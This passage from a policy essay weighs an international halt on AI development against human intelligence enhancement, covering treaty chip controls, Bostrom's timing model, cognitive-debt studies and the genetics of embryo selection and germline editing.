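His more substantial argument is that achieving good outcomes takes more understanding than causing bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build powerful AI can also learn from each failure, whereas people trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. So greater intelligence should help people make AI safe more than it helps them build it recklessly. Benson-Tilsen also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger for themselves. If nearly all the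 most capable people opposed building such systems, the rest would find it harder to dismiss their warnings.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects reasons why enhancement might do harm, although he says he doesn't believe many of them. He distinguishes large training runs, which regulators can detect, from theoretical research that people can do on ordinary computers. Enhancement might speed up the theoretical research most, because a shortage of good ideas holds it back. Passing a law depends more on persuading people, who need time to change their minds, and a few brilliant newcomers can do little to speed that up.

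AI capability research also has practical advantages over safety research. Many teams can work on capability at once, and a quick experiment shows whether an idea works. In safety research, each step often depends on the one before, and many of the hardest problems may not appear until a very powerful system exists.

The effect of enhancement depends on whether it speeds up safety research or capability research more. Suppose that at the present pace, dangerous AI is 20 years away and a method for making it safe is 40. If enhanced people double the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the safety method in 20. Dangerous AI still comes first, and it comes 10 years sooner. To reverse the order, enhancement would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as capability research.

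A halt changes this calculation because capability research no longer sets the deadline. The halt only has to last until the safety work is finished. Enhancement is therefore a much better plan with a halt than without one, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares against McCaleb.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 (estimates in the discussion ranged from about 1 million to 11 million), and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. The evidence is weak, since people choose their work for many reasons and some of them may have considered the risk and found it small. But it counts against the hope that more intelligent researchers would automatically turn away from dangerous work. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through,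 but expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable and that it was also important to find ways to develop other traits, for example through good parenting.

He also raises an objection to his own reversal test. Schools, laws and governments have adapted to people as they are. A rapid change could disrupt those institutions even if a more intelligent society would eventually run them better.

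If the main problem is overconfidence, developers may be able to address it more easily by giving independent reviewers more power and rewarding people for finding mistakes. This would not supply missing scientific ideas, but it could begin immediately, without waiting for a generation of people with enhanced minds.

### Would enhanced people stay trustworthy?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned" because an enhanced person would have much the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, while an AI trained to sound friendly might have nothing like human motives. They think it is reasonable to worry that a small group of geniuses in charge of building superintelligence might seize power. In response, they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

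Benson-Tilsen's assumptions make that plan harder. He expects enhancement to be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be unjust, would cause serious conflict and probably wouldn't work. Yudkowsky and Soares could still choose altruistic people for their team, but they couldn't stop other enhanced people from joining a company or government that wanted to build AI first, so their plan would still depend on the halt staying in force.

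Enhancement may also raise some abilities and neglect others. Scientists would probably aim to increase IQ because they can measure it fairly easily, but they have no comparable test of wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. He adds that the first enhanced people might form a close community with shared blind spots, and that the public might trust them too much.

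If enhancement works only before birth, parents would be making the choice for their children. Some might choose it to recruit their children to a cause such as saving the world, and those children might reasonably resent being raised for that purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that people would understand an enhanced human much better than an advanced AI. An enhanced human would also have ordinary reasons to want humanity to survive, which makes extinction less likely. But sharing human motives gives much less protection against tyranny, since people with ordinary intelligence and emotions have often seized power.

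### Could governments enforce a halt?

One country can't enforce a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

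The coalition would rely mainly on controlling chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones.

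If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them do $6.4 \times 10^{15}$. They could reach the treaty's lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper one of $10^{24}$. A hundred hidden groups of 16 could reach it in 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency, which would be difficult. The hundred groups would cost about \$50 million, which many governments could afford. Inspectors would therefore have to find small groups of chips as well as large data centres.

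Aguirre would build some of the controls into the chips. For example, a monitoring station could send a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. The same hardware could refuse to connect to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its permission. These controls would be less useful for chips that people had already bought, some of which would need new software or physical inspection.

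Controlling ideas is harder. A fixed compute limit, like the thresholds in existing laws, would become less effective as better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. But a few people with notebooks and ordinary computers could do the theoretical research that Benson-Tilsen worries about, and they are much harder to find than a data centre.

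The treaty would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would deprive people of useful AI, end America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of continuing. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it, and offer the treaty as something to have ready if that changes.

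### What would people lose by waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a safe superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

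In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 0.97$$

In this model, 97 percent is only the risk at which the average length of life stops rising. Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk. The figure depends heavily on the promised cures. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 percent.

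The model compares launching now with never launching, but people who want enhancement first propose a delay. Bostrom's more detailed calculations usually favour a delay of less than ten years, or a longer one when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The model's basic figures can also be applied to a 30-year halt. A person with a constant one-in-40 yearly risk of death has a 47 percent chance of surviving the halt. If it reduced the risk from superintelligence to 5 percent, that person could expect about 650 years of life, including the wait. Launching immediately would give more unless the present risk was above roughly 54 percent.

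Yudkowsky and Soares put the present risk far above 54 percent, so this calculation would still lead them to wait. It would not lead someone who puts the risk at 10 percent to wait, but Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive in this paper. Including future generations could greatly strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

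The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Maximising average life expectancy can also mean taking gambles that few people would accept. Even at a 90 percent risk of death, launching is better than never launching in Bostrom's simplest model, because a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years averages 140 years, compared with a certain 40. Many people would choose the 40 years, especially if the gamble also included their children.

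A halt could also deprive people of AI's help in making AI safe. AI researchers who find the problem too hard hope that better models will solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer.

That reply is less persuasive for smaller tasks. AI can already find software flaws, watch other agents for suspicious behaviour and search large numbers of records, and people can check much of this work. The treaty would allow this work to continue with existing models, but people would lose the extra help that the next generation might give. Those models would also help capability research, perhaps more, since its results are easier to measure.

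Yudkowsky and Soares think carefully targeted biotechnology models could speed up work on enhancing human minds. A limit based only on training compute would treat a large biology model like a general one, so the rules would need an exemption for such models and inspectors who could tell whether a developer was abusing the exemption.

### Is it easier to stop now or at human-level AI?

Some people who accept the need for a pause would delay it until AI reaches roughly human level, when it could do the most for safety research. Bostrom finds that the best strategy is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

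Supporters of an earlier halt think the later one would be much harder to achieve. Human-level AI would be worth enormous sums, so companies and governments would have far more to lose by stopping. A model that could speed up safety research could also help a small group do secret capability research that once needed a large team. Scher and colleagues add that chips will spread and supply chains will become less concentrated, so inspectors will have more to find with each year that a halt is delayed.

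Developers would also be under great pressure to continue. If they stopped, they would certainly lose profit and might lose their lead, whereas the disaster they risked by continuing might never happen. They could easily persuade themselves that one more step was safe. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that a company can stop briefly after an accident, but stopping for decades would require a very different commitment.

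Waiting has one important political advantage. If AI takes many people's jobs or causes a frightening accident, voters may demand restrictions that they wouldn't support today. The Hugging Face attack had a little of that effect. Governments might therefore find it easier to agree on a halt later, although it would be harder to enforce. They could make enforcement easier by registering chips and building inspection systems now. Those measures would cost far less than a halt and would be useful whenever it began.

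One of McCaleb's readers, who left a neuroscience doctorate and later turned to AI safety, thought extra effort would delay the loss of control more than it would speed up enhancement. If that is right, people who want enhancement first should probably spend most of their effort on halting AI development.

### Are today's tools weakening human judgement?

Some critics worry that AI is already making people less capable. If so, people's ability to oversee AI could decline just as the need for oversight grows. This claim doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent, and it is Kapoor's main reason for wanting to ration AI.

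The best-known evidence is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 people to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the electrical activity of their brains (electroencephalography, or EEG). Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

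The Next Web reported that the ChatGPT users showed much lower brain engagement while writing and did worse than their unaided peers once they lost the tool. The researchers called this "cognitive debt", a loss of ability that builds up while people use the tool and appears when they stop.

The study only weakly supports that conclusion. With nine people in each group, the uncertainty in an average difference is about one standard deviation either way, so only a very large effect would be clear. The unaided writers had also practised writing without help in three earlier sessions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time and might have caught up after a little practice. Lower brain activity is also expected when a tool does part of a task, and it doesn't show that the brain has lost an ability. The researchers released the study before peer review.

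The study's relevance to oversight is even more doubtful. Writing a short essay is very different from judging a safety case, and the participants were mostly students, who had no professional skill in reviewing AI to lose. A better experiment would give experienced reviewers AI assistance for a year, then ask them to find planted faults without it, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had worked unaided all year.

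Kapoor, who still uses AI extensively, offers his own experience as a warning. His score on a brain-training program fell by 40 to 50 points on a 1,000-point scale after he used AI for reasoning. One person's score can fall for many reasons, and he had nobody to compare himself with.

The tools also have large benefits. The Next Web cites a study of 4,867 software developers in which those with AI assistance completed 26 percent more tasks. A reviewer might, for example, find 50 of 100 planted faults alone and 80 with an AI assistant, but only 40 alone after a year of relying on the assistant. The assistant would still be a great help with most work. But if it shares the weaknesses of the model under review, or is misaligned, the reviewer may have to rely on their own diminished skill.

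This is a good reason to protect unaided skill among people who oversee AI, but a weak reason to keep the tools from everyone else. Evaluation teams could regularly review some cases without AI and compare their results with those of colleagues who use it. Kapoor similarly advises people to think before they prompt, and to keep both the first question and the final decision for themselves.

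## Could human enhancement arrive in time?

Protecting reviewers' unaided skill would not satisfy people who want enhancement first, because they think the task needs people more capable than anyone alive today. Whether their plan could work depends on how much each method might raise ability and how long it would take.

### The target of seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen gives the most specific target. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he hopes to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. That corresponds to an IQ of 205, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so probably none of the 8 billion people alive today do.

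That is roughly why he chose seven. He thinks people will have to solve philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available, so the target has to exceed the ability of today's most able people. He goes no higher because changing the process that creates human beings has many risks, and he sees no need to add to them.

The number is a guess about how hard the problem is. IQ scores rank people against one another, so nobody can calibrate a test at a level no one has reached. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect measure of problem-solving ability and labels his own table comparing the methods "made-up numbers".

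### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can already buy. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos and gives each a polygenic score, a weighted count of many genetic variants that each have a small statistical link to a trait. The parents then have the highest-scoring embryo implanted.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled how much this could raise IQ. Scores vary less among siblings than among strangers, with only half the variance. If a score explains a share $r^2$ of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of $n$ embryos should on average produce a gain of

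$$\text{gain} = 15 \times \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}} \times m_n$$

Here $m_n$ is the average highest value in $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The score that Karavani and colleagues tested explained 4.3 percent of the variation, so $r$ is about 0.21. Five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, then give a gain of about 2.6 points, and ten give 3.4. The team's simulations, which used real people's DNA, gave about 2.5 and 3 points.

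Seven standard deviations is 105 points, about 40 times the gain from five embryos. Producing more embryos helps little. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical geneticist calculates that doubling the gain from ten embryos would take about 1,000.

*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that newer polygenic scores explain up to 11 percent of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people, which would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 5.4 IQ points. But part of that accuracy comes from differences between families, which can't help parents choose between siblings. Allowing for this, The Infinitesimal estimates that an ideal score could add at most about 6 points with ten embryos. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points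 on average. *Embryo selection*, an older independent analysis by Gwern, put the upper limit at 9 points.

These are averages, and parents can't count on them for a particular child. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even with a score explaining 15 percent of the variation in IQ, the highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 percent range from 88 to 125. About one such child in four would be below average. The team also studied large families with grown children. The child with the top score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

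Small gains could still matter across a large group. Among 100,000 children, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If selection raised everyone by 2.5 points without changing the spread, there would be about 230. That would produce more scientists of very high ability, but none beyond the present human range.

Nobody seems to have shown that children selected this way grow up more intelligent. *Foretelling the Future* (2025), a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the data come from models, not clinical results. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that fertility clinics don't offer such screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready.

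Parents could in theory repeat the process every generation. At 6 points each time, reaching Benson-Tilsen's target would take 18 generations, or about 450 years.

### Germline editing

Germline engineering would fit those generations into months of laboratory work. Scientists would alter a cell's DNA and grow a baby from it, so that the child carried the changes in every cell and could pass them on. They could edit many variants directly or combine the best chromosomes from several cells. A third method, iterated meiotic selection, would make cells shuffle their chromosomes as the body does when it forms eggs and sperm. Scientists would keep the best results, combine them and repeat the process.

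Benson-Tilsen estimates that the third method could produce a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average in a few months, for very roughly \$100,000. He assumes that scores correlate with IQ at about one third, so the child would gain about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Even this estimate, which comes from an advocate, is less than half of his target.

A score of ten would produce a gain of seven standard deviations only if its correlation with IQ were 0.7, so that it explained 49 percent of the variation in IQ. Experts disagree about whether scores can become that accurate. Gwern thought common variants could explain more than 44 percent if researchers measured intelligence well, for a gain of at least 6.6 standard deviations. The Infinitesimal puts the ceiling within families at 14 percent, which would limit the gain to 3.7.

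Both figures assume that the effects of thousands of variants simply add up. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* supports this within the natural range. People three standard deviations above the mean on such a score did about one to two standard deviations better on cognitive and educational measures, with no sign of nonlinearity at the extremes. A score ten standard deviations above the mean would be far outside that range. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall professional basketball player whose score for height was only a little more than four standard deviations above the mean.

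In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He had targeted a single gene, to protect against HIV, whereas raising intelligence substantially would require changing a great many. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* quotes Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo tests, as saying that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

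Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is correcting the chemical marks that control which genes in a cell are active. A cell must have the right pattern of marks to develop into a healthy baby. Scientists don't fully understand that pattern or know how to restore it in a cell they have altered in the laboratory.

### Gene therapy, brain implants, drugs and training

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. One idea is to edit the genes in an adult's brain cells. Doctors already use gene therapy for some inherited diseases, but nobody seems to have used it to make a healthy person more intelligent. Editing molecules are hard to deliver throughout the brain and can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes have also had their effect by adulthood. Benson-Tilsen guesses that the gain could be two or three standard deviations at best, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

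Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to exchange signals with neurons. They have allowed paralysed people to type and control a computer mouse. This restores lost abilities but doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a screen already gets information into the brain quite efficiently. An implant that loaded knowledge directly would have to store it in the form the brain uses, which neuroscientists are far from understanding.

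Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, because neurons might learn to use the new links by themselves. He thinks this would take more than a million connections within one brain, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each tenfold increase took five years, engineers would need at least ten years to reach a million, and they couldn't find out whether the connections improved thinking until then. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, but he doubts it would make them much better at philosophical problems.

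Drugs and training would be the quickest to use. Stimulants can help people concentrate, and training improves performance on the tasks people practise, but Benson-Tilsen dismisses both as far too weak for his purpose. Preventing lead poisoning may be a better way to raise ability in the near term. One reader of his essay *New cause area* (2026) put the cost at less than \$1 per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen agrees that prevention should be a priority, but it protects ordinary ability and would not raise the upper limit of human ability.

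He also doubts that the adult methods would arrive sooner than the genetic ones. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he argues that geneticists can learn from billions of natural differences between living people, whereas someone who tries a new brain treatment may wait a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it improves human reasoning. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests through practice, which makes small gains from a treatment hard to detect. If researchers needed ten rounds of two-year experiments, the work would take 20 years, about as long as a child takes to grow up.

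That comparison favours the method he works on, and he admits he could easily be wrong. He says he would probably join an adult programme if it had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### How safety, consent and access affect the schedule

Embryos can't consent to genetic changes as adults can to a risky operation, so a cautious regulator might let a few hundred edited children grow up before allowing wider use, which would add about 20 years. Regulators might shorten this delay by approving larger changes in stages, although some harmful effects might appear only in adulthood.

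The risks are hard to estimate because variants linked to intelligence also affect other traits. Carmi Lab warns that selecting for higher IQ could raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Benson-Tilsen replies that the link with autism is slight, that most psychiatric conditions become less common as IQ rises, and that parents could select against the exceptions. Disease screening has much wider support, but *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (September 2026) found that even its long-term effects on children's health remain unknown.

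Politics could cause longer delays than biology. Benson-Tilsen estimates that public opinion is split about 45 to 55 on using these methods to prevent disease and 30 to 70 on using them to raise intelligence. Several readers objected to his essay because of the history of eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder. One warned that Benson-Tilsen would have no control over how governments used the technology, and that societies that embraced it might treat others as inferior. He answers that the technology should be cheap, voluntary and open to everyone, and that liberal democracies should develop it first.

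Wide access also matters to his plan because he doesn't know how to enhance wisdom, creativity or persistence, so he hopes that some of the enhanced people will have these qualities by chance. If one in 1,000 had the right combination, a team of 100 would require 100,000 enhanced children. At \$100,000 each, that would cost \$10 billion. A large government could afford this, but the plan would also need a great many willing parents. Present scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, which would exclude some of these parents.

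### How long would AI have to wait?

A child born in 2027 would be 15 in 2042. By that year, according to AI researchers' combined forecast, there is an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some people at AI companies expect dangerous systems within a few years, while other forecasters expect them to take decades.

The length of halt that a method requires is

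$$H = D + G + W - A$$

where $D$ is the time needed to develop the method, $G$ the time for enhanced children to become researchers, $W$ the time they need to solve the problem, and $A$ the time until dangerous AI would arrive without a halt. The table allows ten years for the research itself and 20 to 25 for children to grow up and train. It assumes that germline engineering takes 10 to 20 years to develop, gene therapy and implants 20 to 30, and drugs or training at most 5. These development times are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable forecast.

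| Method | Plausible gain | Years until the first enhanced researchers | Halt if dangerous AI is 5 years away | Halt if it is 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 2.5 to 6 IQ points | 20 to 25 | 25 to 30 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Germline engineering | 50 points or more (advocate's guess) | 30 to 45 | 35 to 50 years | 20 to 35 years |
| Adult gene therapy | At most 30 to 45 points (advocate's guess) | 20 to 30 | 25 to 35 years | 10 to 20 years |
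| Brain implants | Unknown | 20 to 30 | 25 to 35 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Drugs and training | Small | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 years | None |

The methods that could be ready soonest offer the smallest gains. Only germline engineering could plausibly produce a gain near seven standard deviations, and it would need a halt of 35 to 50 years if dangerous AI is close. A trial that waited for the first children to grow up would extend the halt to between 55 and 70 years. Governments would have to keep it in force through many changes of leadership.

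### Does speeding up enhancement help if AI will probably come first?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if human-level AI arrived within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will. He argues that today's models learned most of their skills by imitating human work, and that faster coding won't speed up the most important research by much. METR found that AI had probably helped Anthropic double its pace. This weakens the second argument but doesn't refute it, because AI was still mostly assisting human researchers.

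His main reply doesn't require AI to be slow. Suppose there is a constant chance $h$ each year that dangerous AI arrives, and that enhanced people would end the danger in year 50. Extra funding that brought this forward to year 40 would save humanity in every case where the AI would have arrived between those dates. The chance of that is

$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

With $h$ at 5 percent a year, the gain is about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent, dangerous AI has an even chance of arriving within seven years, but the gain is still about 1 point. A 1-point reduction in extinction risk would be worth a great deal. Benson-Tilsen adds that very few people work on enhancement, so one more person might achieve more there than in the larger field of AI safety.

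However, the benefit nearly disappears if AI is very close. If the chance of AI arriving is 20 percent a year, the benefit falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that dangerous AI always causes extinction, that enhanced people always prevent it, and that extra effort can gain ten years. If enhanced people succeeded only half the time, the benefit would be half as large.

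A halt would make faster enhancement much more valuable. If governments prevented dangerous AI for 30 years and the chance then became 10 percent a year, saving the same ten years would be worth

$$0.9^{10} - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 percentage points instead of 1. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point when he says that bringing a long-term solution forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He treats a pause as the top priority but thinks people would waste it if they did nothing to prepare for its end.

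One reader of *New cause area* suggested reversing the order by building safe AI first and then using it to develop enhancement. That would probably be the fastest way to enhance people, but it doesn't address the concern that present-day humans can't make such AI safe.

### Would enhancement need the AI it is meant to replace?

If scientists needed highly capable AI to develop human enhancement, a halt on AI would block the enhancement it was supposed to make possible. This problem is more serious for some enhancement methods than others.

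Polygenic scores need large collections of DNA and test results but little computing power by AI standards. Fitting a score to a million variants in a million people, with 10,000 repetitions to refine the weights, takes very roughly $10^{16}$ operations, a millionth of the lower training threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The main obstacle to germline engineering is in cell biology, where experiments take time however good the software is. AI might help researchers choose experiments and interpret the results, but it doesn't seem indispensable.

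Yudkowsky and Soares would in any case allow narrow AI for biomedical research, according to *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* on their book's website. A program can predict how a molecule behaves without being able to run a company or hack a network.

The problem is more serious for methods that copy brains or connect them to computers. To load knowledge into a brain, scientists would have to learn how the brain represents it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that partial progress could give AI researchers useful ideas before biologists finish the work. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* similarly argued that any implanted computer chip able to add much to a person's thinking could itself become a superintelligence.

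Brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, may be the most dangerous route. An emulation could run faster than a brain, and its owners could freely copy and alter it. Benson-Tilsen warns that even partial success could be a major advance towards human-level AI, and that errors in the copy could distort its values. Under a halt that allowed this research, emulations would therefore need as much scrutiny as any other AI system.
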